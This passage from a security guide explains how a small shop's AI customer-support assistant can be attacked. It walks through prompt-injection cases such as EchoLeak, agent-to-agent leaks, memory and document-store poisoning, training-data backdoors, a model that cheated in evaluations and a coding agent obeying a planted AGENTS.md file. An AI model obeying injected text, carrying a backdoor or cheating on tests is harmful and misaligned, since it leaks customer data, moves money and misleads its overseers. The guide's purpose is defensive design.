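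The scores warrant some caution. Mantell and Stewart warn that some rest on only a few tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the leading open-weight model broke instructions in some evaluations. The scores may also overstate the danger to a well-defended company. For example, AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an attack.

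Attackers can still use AI during the gap. Some, including those whose accounts Anthropic banned, use closed models despite the safeguards, and others already use open tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The most practical warning comes from *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), which showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The attacks worked on six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. A provider that installs updates monthly should now plan to install the important ones within days, and to switch off any exposed part that can't wait for the fix.

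### Common failures

Teams often receive more alerts than they can read. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published in late October, Lambert (2026) described an "onslaught of critical vulnerability disclosures" that people had begun to call "Black October", and cited a report that emergency response teams were under strain. At ten minutes per alert, a small firm would need fifty hours to read 300 alerts a month. If a program first compared the alerts with the parts list and discarded nine in ten, reading the rest would take five hours. Reports of attacks on models often name no product, so a person still has to read them.

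Sometimes everyone reads an alert but nobody acts, because the shop assumes that its provider is dealing with it and the provider assumes that the company that trained the model is. The ministry states that the Japanese guideline is not meant to determine who is responsible for a given threat, so the contract should do that. Each company should also name a person who is responsible for responding and give them the authority to act. For example, an engineer should be able to switch off the refund tool during an attack on Saturday without waiting until Monday for permission.

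Some companies keep a list of risks that has no connection to their system. They copy the ten headings from OWASP, rate each one "high" or "medium", and file the result for the auditor. A company can test its list by picking one of the system's tools and asking which entries concern it. If nobody can answer, the company won't know which decisions to reopen when that tool changes.

Finally, teams tend to rank attacks by publicity. The theft of a famous company's model may get far more coverage than another prompt injection, and a worried director may ask for a defence against model extraction first. In the worked example, that would mean addressing the $5,000 risk before the $20,000 one. Publicity can still matter, because criminals may copy an attack they see in the news. If that seems likely, the team should raise its estimate of the number of attempts and compare the expected losses again.

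## Planning and design: prompt injection and the powers given to agents

The shop's provider can decide to cap refunds during design, before anyone writes code, and the team should record that decision in the threat model. The six agencies' guidance on agents recommends threat modelling, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. A small team can begin the assistant's threat model with three lists.

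### A threat model for the assistant

The team should first list what it needs to protect. Customers' names, addresses and orders belong at the top, because a leak would harm people who never agreed to take the risk. The list should also include the money available for refunds, the accuracy of the answers, the computing bill, and the passwords and keys that let the tools reach other systems.

The next list covers every kind of text that reaches the model, and who can write it.

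| Text | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider's staff |
| Customer's message | Anyone with a web browser |
| Tracking page | The courier's staff, and senders if the page shows their notes |
| Manuals and returns policy | Shop staff, manufacturers and anyone else who can add files to the document store |
| FAQ pages based on past inquiries | Indirectly, anyone who has sent an inquiry |
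| Order records | The shop's software, and customers, who type their own names and delivery notes |
| Notes the assistant keeps from earlier conversations | Indirectly, whoever wrote the text it was reading at the time |

Only the system prompt comes entirely from people the provider has reason to trust. Order records can contain whatever a customer types in the delivery notes box, which is easy to overlook because staff think of the database as internal.

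The team's last list should name each tool and the worst that someone could do with it, since David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the tools.

| Tool | Worst use |
|---|---|
| Order lookup | Reading every customer's address and orders |
| Web page reader | Sending data to an outside address |
| Document search | Reading internal files that somebody stored by mistake |
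| Refunds | Paying out money on any order |
| Memory | Leaving text that affects later conversations |

Six sources of untrusted text and five tools make 30 combinations, few enough to review one at a time. For each, the team should set a limit or write down why none is needed. A sixth tool would add six combinations.

### Why an LLM can't tell data from instructions

Many developers first compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the site's database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command before any values are added, so the database never runs a value as a command.

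An LLM doesn't separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text before it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in a CV that instructs the model to approve it, the model may follow the instruction. Training and labelling can make this less likely, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have, so David C doubts that developers can ever eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

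In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone with less authority tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can fix the flaw completely in an LLM, and he advises developers to limit its authority instead. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit an LLM.

This makes prompt injection mainly a design problem, because rewording the system prompt doesn't change what the tools can do. David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Websites already depended on databases by the time SQL injection peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of leaks before safer methods became standard.

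### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mail and documents. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot to its mixing of e-mail from outsiders with a company's internal documents. Copilot's answers could also make an employee's computer contact an outside address without a click. An attacker only had to e-mail a Copilot user. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the attacker could then obtain information that Copilot could read for that employee, including chat histories and documents. Microsoft already filtered injected instructions and restricted outgoing links, but researchers got past both defenses.

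Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June, and knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. That description is fair if "real-world" refers to the product, but only researchers are known to have used the exploit.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both agreed that the attacker needed no account and no action from the victim.

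Microsoft knew about the flaw for about five months before its customers did. Customers could have reduced the damage only by restricting in advance what Copilot could read. The same is true of other hosted services. In *CVE-2026-42824*, an entry for a later Copilot flaw that could disclose information, Microsoft also tells customers that there is nothing for them to do.

### Training and filters

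Some developers train models to give trusted instructions priority over anything that arrives as data. If this worked perfectly, every product built on the model would be safe from prompt injection without a redesign. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) called the approach promising in the long term but said no major provider yet offered a model that was robust enough.

Models have improved since then. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 949 test cases for each of five models. With no other defence, the older GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's aim in 36% of cases and GPT-5.5 in none. But the attacks were fixed, and the researchers warn that attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model tested.

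A filter is a program, separate from the model, that inspects incoming text and removes or blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. Developers can add one to almost any system, which makes filters attractive to small companies. Filters that rely on lists of forbidden phrases are the weakest, because attackers can reword their instructions in endless ways.

Filters can also remove text that the assistant needs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which two filters cut agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. The shop should expect some trouble of this kind because its returns policy and product manuals are mostly instructions.

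Both methods are still worth using. They reduce the share of attempts that succeed, but neither limits what happens when one does.

### Keeping untrusted text away from control

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a different kind of defence, CaMeL, in 2025. They assumed that hostile text would sometimes mislead a model, so they designed CaMeL to limit the consequences. The design follows Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two LLMs.

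Suppose the shop used CaMeL and a customer asked where a parcel was. A planning model would receive the question and a description of the tools, but not the tracking page. It would write a short program to look up the order, open the page, find the delivery date and send it to the customer. A second model, which has no tools, would read the page and extract the date. Ordinary software would run the program, track where each piece of data came from, and check the company's rules before every use of a tool. If the page contained an instruction to issue a refund, no refund would be issued, because the program has no refund step and the second model can't add one.

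The page could still contain false information. If the program is written to refund the customer when a parcel is lost, a false report of a loss will trigger a refund and the shop will lose the money. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and don't count it as a failure of CaMeL, because the plan already allowed for a refund.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL also trusts the user. This suits an office assistant, whose user is the likely victim of an attack. On a public website, the user may be the attacker. If a customer demands an undeserved refund, CaMeL treats the demand as trusted input, so the shop would need separate limits on what customers can obtain by asking.

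### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the models. Tallam and Miller report that, under its strict policy, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test with simulated e-mail, banking and travel bookings. CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for the median task, so a conversation that cost the shop two cents would cost about five and a half cents with CaMeL.

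Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Nearly all of the average gain in security came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks rarely or never succeeded against the two strongest models even without CaMeL, so on this evidence alone, a company that added CaMeL to them would give up a good deal of usefulness for very little extra safety. The case for adding it to a strong model depends on attacks that the test didn't include.

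CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents send requests to each other. An agent may handle outside text safely and then include it in a request to another agent, which treats the whole request as trusted. In one demonstration, text in a database caused the last of three agents to e-mail job applicants' details to an outsider, although all three were running CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. No attack then succeeded, but the average task completion rate fell by a further 3.2 percentage points. If the shop divides its assistant into several agents, it has to protect the messages between them too.

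Much of CaMeL's protection depends on the rules the company writes. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examined attacks that pass off false data as genuine instead of giving instructions. CaMeL reduced their success rate from 49.1% to 25.0% without such rules, and only to 23.1% with its normal rules. Its strictest mode stopped them all, but complete rules are much harder to write for a real system than for a test.

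*INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that run commands on a computer and found no measurable protection. A model trained to resist injection did better. The control kept CaMeL's central principle but not the full system, so the result is mainly a reason to be cautious about simplified copies.

David C cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on dealing with prompt injection through design. Like David C, its designers accept that hostile text can mislead a model. They show that if the steps of a task are known in advance, software can prevent outside text from adding new ones. This is harder when a user says something like "do everything on my to-do list", because the list decides what the agent does. Ma and colleagues found that attacks were most successful on such open-ended requests, unless the defence restricted the agent's actions. Most of the shop's customers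 probably want one of a dozen things, so its assistant is well suited to a design with fixed steps.

### Tools, memory and document stores

Agents increase the possible damage because they can act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the full text of the six agencies' guidance, describes an imaginary customer-support agent much like the shop's. Its owner adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can use the agent to change accounts and then reach other agents that handle billing and refunds.

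The shop could prevent much of this by checking permissions every time the assistant uses a tool. It should also record which text led to each action. The agencies warn that logs list an agent's actions under the agent's own trusted name, so a false refund may look like routine work.

Memory can make an attack last longer. Suppose the assistant writes a note after each conversation so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. Hostile text in a note can affect conversations weeks after the courier has cleaned up its page. In HiddenLayer's demonstration against OpenClaw, a web page gave an outsider lasting control of an agent.

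Memory is safest when it holds very little. The shop could store a few fixed facts, such as a customer's preferred language, instead of free text. It could also keep each customer's notes separate so that one person's can't affect another's. If it needs free text, it should delete notes after a set time and record the source of each one, so that staff can remove everything that came from a bad page.

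Hostile text in a document store can affect many people, because one forged manual may reach every customer who asks about that product. Only named employees should be able to add documents, and someone should read any FAQ page that software writes from customers' messages before it goes into the store. Staff can delete a bad document in minutes, but removing the effects of poisoned training data may mean retraining the model.

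### How common injection is on the web

Security companies often publish alarming counts without saying how they obtained them. Two studies from 2026 explain their methods.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about prompt injection, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. They sorted these by apparent aim, and some injections have more than one aim.

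| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or corrupting its output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing information | 13 |

Most came from website owners, many of whom were trying to keep AI systems away from their content. Theft was very rare, but it mainly targeted customer-support agents because they often have access to customer data and internal systems. The low total therefore shouldn't reassure the shop much.

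The injections seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models by having them summarise pages containing the injections, and even small models given plain text followed them in only 8% of trials. In six cases, a model flagged the injection but still followed it. The test involved no tools, so it didn't measure how often a complete agent would take a harmful action.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to human readers, so an employee who opened the tracking page to check it would probably see nothing wrong. Converting a page to plain text can increase the risk because it removes signs that text was hidden. Models obeyed the injections more often when given plain text than when given the page's code, although some of the smaller models failed on the code because it was too long.

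Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It found many pranks, some attempts to promote businesses, and a few crude attempts to steal data. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't say how many there were, so the absolute increase could be large or tiny.

Both searches used public web archives, which leave out e-mail, most social media and pages behind a login. They also relied on known wording, so they would miss unfamiliar attacks. The true number is certainly higher, though nobody knows by how much. The shop cannot use either study to work out how likely somebody is to target its courier's page.

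### Giving the assistant fewer powers

Developers can start with the order lookup. The system prompt may tell the assistant never to discuss other customers' orders, but hostile text can override a prompt. The website already has a record of who has signed in, so the software around the model can add that customer's account number to every search and prevent the model from changing it. The assistant could then look up only that customer's orders, even if hostile text completely misled it.

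David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who can write on the tracking page has no right to issue refunds, so once the assistant has read that page, it should lose the refund tool for the rest of the conversation. Customers whose parcels are lost would then have to wait for a staff member, which is inconvenient but much safer.

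The shop may not need the page. If the courier offers a data feed, ordinary software can fetch a status from a fixed list, such as "delivered" or "delayed", and nobody can hide instructions in it. This removes a row from the threat model and probably costs less than having an LLM read the page.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this means the assistant could neither see customers' addresses nor issue refunds. Many companies will ignore this advice, but they should at least have to explain why the benefit is worth the risk.

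### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, written by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, describes Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Copilot had all three when researchers found EchoLeak. An attacker can't steal private data if the agent can't access it or can't send it out.

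Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The shop's assistant has all three even without the refund tool, because it reads outside text, sees order data and can open web addresses. One solution is to give the tracking page to a separate component that has no customer data and can return only a date and a status. If that component could return a free-text summary, hostile text could pass to the main assistant, as it did between agents running CaMeL.

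The rule helps less when the customer is the attacker, because the assistant can leak data through the chat window, which the shop can't close. The shop can protect other people's data only by keeping it out of the assistant's reach. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences, so an agent that follows it can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads untrusted text and private data but can't send data to an attacker could still give a customer a wrong answer.

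### Asking people to approve

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. But people who see too many requests begin to approve them without reading them. Tallam and Miller call this "prompt fatigue".

In the earlier example of the shop, four injections a year succeeded. If the shop issues 30,000 refunds a year, an employee who checked them all would see one false refund in every 7,500. With false refunds that rare, almost anyone would get used to clicking "approve" without checking carefully.

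Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. Looking something up would need only a basic automatic check, a change within the user's own account might need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need stronger approval. If one refund in twenty exceeded $200 and staff checked only those, they would have 1,500 to check a year, or about six per working day, which is few enough to look at each properly. Smaller refunds would need an automatic daily limit, since an attacker could otherwise make many of them.

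The approval screen should show the order, the amount and the destination of the money, all taken directly from the shop's database. The assistant's explanation can appear below these details, but employees shouldn't have to rely on it, because hostile text may have influenced it. The refuse button should be as easy to use as the approve button, and managers shouldn't judge staff only by how quickly they clear the queue.

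### Keeping secrets out of prompts

An attacker may get an assistant to repeat anything in its prompt. Of the 13 theft attempts that Khodayari and colleagues found, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets. Passwords and access keys should therefore stay in the software that runs the tools. That software can look up an order for the model without giving it the database password.

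Other confidential details also end up in prompts, such as the largest refund the shop will offer before involving a manager. A customer who learned that figure could ask for exactly that amount. The refund software can enforce the limit without it being in the prompt. Before launch, the team should read the system prompt as if the shop were about to publish it on its website, and move anything that should stay private out of the prompt.

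## Data and training: poisoned data, tampered models and compromised software

Decisions made in planning also give some protection against attacks on training. For example, a refund limit enforced by ordinary software still works if the model behind the assistant is compromised. But these decisions can't stop a compromised model from giving customers false answers, or a software update from leaking a developer's passwords. Developers at this stage take in a lot of outside material, including text, finished models, code packages and the tools their engineers use.

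### How poisoned data reaches a model

Pre-training text comes mostly from the public web, so an attacker only needs to control some pages that the developer will copy. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text, which often comes from contractors, customers or staff. If the shop's provider fine-tunes a model on old customer conversations, a stranger can add to that collection by chatting with the assistant.

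Developers also train models on feedback. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the LLM so that its answers score well. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied how an attacker could plant a backdoor at this step by poisoning the preferences. If the thumbs-up button under the assistant's answers feeds into training, every customer can slightly influence how the assistant behaves.

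A developer has a fair chance of noticing poisoned data that makes a model worse in general. A backdoor is harder to find because it has no effect until an input contains its trigger. For example, the shop's fraud model might score orders accurately for years but approve any order whose delivery note contains a certain phrase, which testers will almost certainly never type unless they know it.

### The 250-document study

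*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. Researchers had previously asked what percentage of the training data an attacker would have to control. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly, and Anthropic calls it the largest investigation of poisoning to date.

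The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. The team trained every combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

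The researchers chose a harmless backdoor that was supposed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured the change in perplexity, which is high when each word is hard to predict from the words before it, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

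| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

The last column is based on the average length of the poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens. It uses 0.1% because an earlier experiment assumed attackers controlled that share.

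Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other experiments. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference to the attack's success.

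### Why the number matters more than the percentage

One determined person could write the 250 documents needed for this kind of attack, so a developer's threat model for training data should include individuals with a grudge as well as governments and criminal groups. Large models would be fairly safe if an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, because few people could plant 155,000 documents without anyone noticing.

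Larger collections also give attackers more places to plant a document. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it enters training data. According to Souly and colleagues, that would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training collection. This is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to compromise the 13-billion-parameter model.

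Spot checks are unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. If the largest model's training documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. For the smallest model, the chance would be about 19%.

Developers shouldn't assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are harmless, though. The study tested only three quantities, so the minimum for this behaviour is between 100 and 250, and other behaviours may need fewer documents or many more.

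### How far the result goes

Anthropic describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A model can learn to write gibberish much more easily than it can learn to, say, misuse a refund tool in particular circumstances. The study did not test whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, while many commercial LLMs have far more and train on trillions of tokens.

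Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive post-training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. One team found that gibberish backdoors survived, but only in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but it hadn't planted them during pre-training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

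The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters without knowing which pages the developer will copy. The study is strong evidence that large collections don't dilute poison the way people had assumed, but it doesn't show that anyone has compromised a commercial model this way.

A newer experiment makes diluting poisoned data with clean examples look even less reliable. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers (ones that conflict with what its developers want) about 7% of the time, roughly the same as before training. When the poisoned examples made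 up only 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate rose to 16% with that prompt but didn't change with an ordinary one.

According to the researchers, a model trained only on poisoned examples does not learn to connect the bad behaviour with the trigger, because every example contains the trigger. Clean examples without the trigger supply the contrast. The experiments used small models and data sets that the researchers built for the purpose, so the effect may be rare in practice. But a team could buy a data set, train a trial model on it, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by mixing the data with its own. The team should also test the model trained on the final mixture.

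### Official advice on securing data

The fullest official advice on training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's announcement of 22 May, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends the guide to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of the advice would suit any company that trains a model.

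The agencies want developers to track provenance, which means recording where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. They also recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. A digital signature also proves who approved the file. Whoever supplies the original data should sign it, and anyone who later changes it should sign the new version. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and stop the training if the check fails.

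The shop's provider could start with one record for each file of old conversations, giving the file's source, date and hash and the name of the person who removed the customers' addresses. It could then check any report of poisoned data against these records within minutes.

A hash only shows whether a file has changed since it was hashed, so a file that was already poisoned at that point will pass every later check. The agencies therefore give separate advice for different data sources.

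| Source of data | Weak point | The agencies' advice | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made lists of web addresses | A page may change hands after the list comes out | List makers attach a hash to each item, and developers discard items that don't match | Material that was bad from the start |
| Copies of sites that anyone can edit | A copy may catch a bad edit before volunteers correct it | Use only copies that a trusted party has verified | Subtle edits that look reasonable to a reviewer |
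| Pages collected directly from the web | Nobody has selected or checked them | Trust an item only if it appears on many sites | False text that people have copied widely |
| User feedback | Anyone who uses the system can supply it | Protect it like training data, and test the model again | Ratings that look honest one at a time |

Attacking the first source can cost very little. The agencies say that an attacker can often buy enough expired web addresses to poison a data set effectively for roughly $1,000, and that $60 was enough in some cases.

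If a developer followed the advice on web pages and trusted only text that appeared on ten independent sites, an attacker would need 2,500 pages to plant 250 documents. But the developer would also discard most original writing, which appears in only one place. The agencies suggest that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it for now. That is sensible for the shop's provider, which needs a few thousand good conversations far more than a copy of the web. The suggestion doesn't help companies that pre-train LLMs, and the agencies admit that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering at that scale.

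The agencies' suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, provided that these are few, now looks weak. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked just as well when there was more than 20 times as much clean text. More clean data may still help if the model trains on it after the poisoned data, as in the German experiment, but developers can't arrange that order unless they know where the poisoned data is.

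The agencies also give a rule for telling poisoning from data drift, which is the gradual change in what users type or buy. They say slow changes in performance are more likely to be drift and sudden ones more likely to be an attack. The rule may work for poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance, but it won't detect a backdoor, because performance doesn't change until someone uses the trigger.

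### Models from outside

Most companies that build assistants don't pre-train their own models, so they depend on the model's maker to be careful with training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise these companies to seek assurances from the maker about its data sources, and to consider requiring a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised data. The agencies also recommend tracking a model's lineage, because a fine-tuned model can inherit a fault from the model it came from.

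The word "known" weakens the certificate, since a maker who never looked for poison could sign it truthfully. A small company also has little power to demand one from a laboratory that gives its model away. The certificate is more useful in a paid contract, where it gives the customer a claim against a supplier who ignored a warning.

Tampering after training is easier to deal with. If the maker signs the model file, the provider can confirm that nobody has altered it since. The provider should get the maker's signing key from the maker's own website, because an impostor can publish a tampered model under a similar name with their own valid signature. The signature doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the maker signed it.

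A model file may also contain malicious code that runs when somebody opens it. Formats that store only data, such as Safetensors, avoid this, although some models also need code from their publisher to run. The provider should first open any new model on an isolated machine that has no passwords, customer data or internet connection. This limits what malicious code can steal, but it doesn't make the model's answers trustworthy, and the protection ends when the provider moves the model to its working servers.

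### The LiteLLM compromise

The attacks on LiteLLM that Microsoft described involved gateways that their owners had left open to the internet. On 24 March 2026, attackers compromised the LiteLLM package itself, publishing two versions that contained malicious code on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers install Python code.

The attackers got in through a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the company checked its code with a scanner called Trivy. It hadn't pinned the scanner to a specific version, and its build system ran a copy that attackers had already compromised. All steps of the build shared one environment, which also contained long-lived passwords for publishing new releases. The attackers appear to have stolen these passwords and uploaded their own versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's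 normal release process.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 as affected. The same versions appear in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, and in CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign*, a notice about the wider series of attacks. The malicious code collected database passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets from the computers that installed it and sent them to the attackers.

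According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and programs downloaded the false versions more than 119,000 times. The number of victims is probably much lower, because automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the other numbers better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute for the false versions alone. Over the longer period, the rate is about 780 a minute, just under half the usual rate, which agrees with PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations fetch the newest version. The longer period is therefore the better one for checking old logs, and the period in LiteLLM's own instructions,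 which runs until 16:00 UTC, is better still.

Anyone who had installed either version had to replace every password and key that the affected computer could reach, because the attackers might have copied them. LiteLLM published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. It has also started to separate the steps of its build, replace its long-lived publishing passwords with short-lived ones, and sign its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software.

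Users of the official Docker image were safe because LiteLLM had set exact versions for the packages inside it. Others got the false version without choosing LiteLLM, because another package, such as a framework for building agents, had installed it. If the shop's provider had rebuilt the assistant that morning on a computer that held the password for the order database, the attackers could have stolen the password even though the provider had kept it out of the prompt.

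### Fixed versions and waiting periods

PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. With a lock file, rebuilding the assistant on 24 March would have installed the same LiteLLM as the day before. The hashes are necessary because a version number alone doesn't guarantee that the files are the same. By July 2026, PyPI had begun to refuse new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a statement by its engineer Seth Larson that Willison reproduced. Before that change, someone with a stolen publishing password could have added a malicious file to an old and trusted release, although PyPI knew of no case of this.

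Software also has to check the hash properly. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2026. It affected four coding agents (AI agents that write and run programs) from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google. Each agent let users lock a plugin to a reviewed version and requested that version correctly, but never verified that the code it received was the same.

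A lock file protects a company only until somebody updates it, so PyPI also suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. Three days would have been long enough to avoid the attack on LiteLLM and a similar one on the package telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. Waiting depends on other people finding the problem. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and it might have received fewer if every user had waited three days. Security researchers who scan new releases would still have had a chance to catch the attack.

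Waiting also delays security fixes, and attackers can now turn some fixes into working attacks before users install them. The provider should make an exception for updates that repair a published vulnerability, as two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, do by default. For other updates, the provider loses very little by waiting.

### Instruction files and extensions for coding agents

Engineers' computers also need protection. A coding agent usually has the same access as the engineer who runs it, and it reads text that other people wrote. When it starts work in a folder, it typically looks there for an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, and follows it. This is convenient when the engineer controls the project.

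On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported such a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. An agent working in that folder followed the file's instructions because it treated the folder as trustworthy, even though websites can save files there. The agent tried to install a malicious package, but the company's software stopped it before any code ran. In its own tests, the company got similar files to work on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

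Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever Security showed that a website could have put it there, but this one case doesn't support its headline claim that attackers are dropping such files "from the web". Its figures on reach are also unclear. In one place it reports that half of the companies it measured had employees who used coding agents, and in another that about half of its customers ran one inside the Downloads folder, which would be much more worrying. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that the company sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its numbers. The package is no longer available from its registry.

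The fix is simple and free. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, advises engineers never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control, and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run. Forever Security says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because the agents worked as designed. That seems too generous, since a developer could make an agent ask before following an instruction file from a folder it hasn't worked in before.

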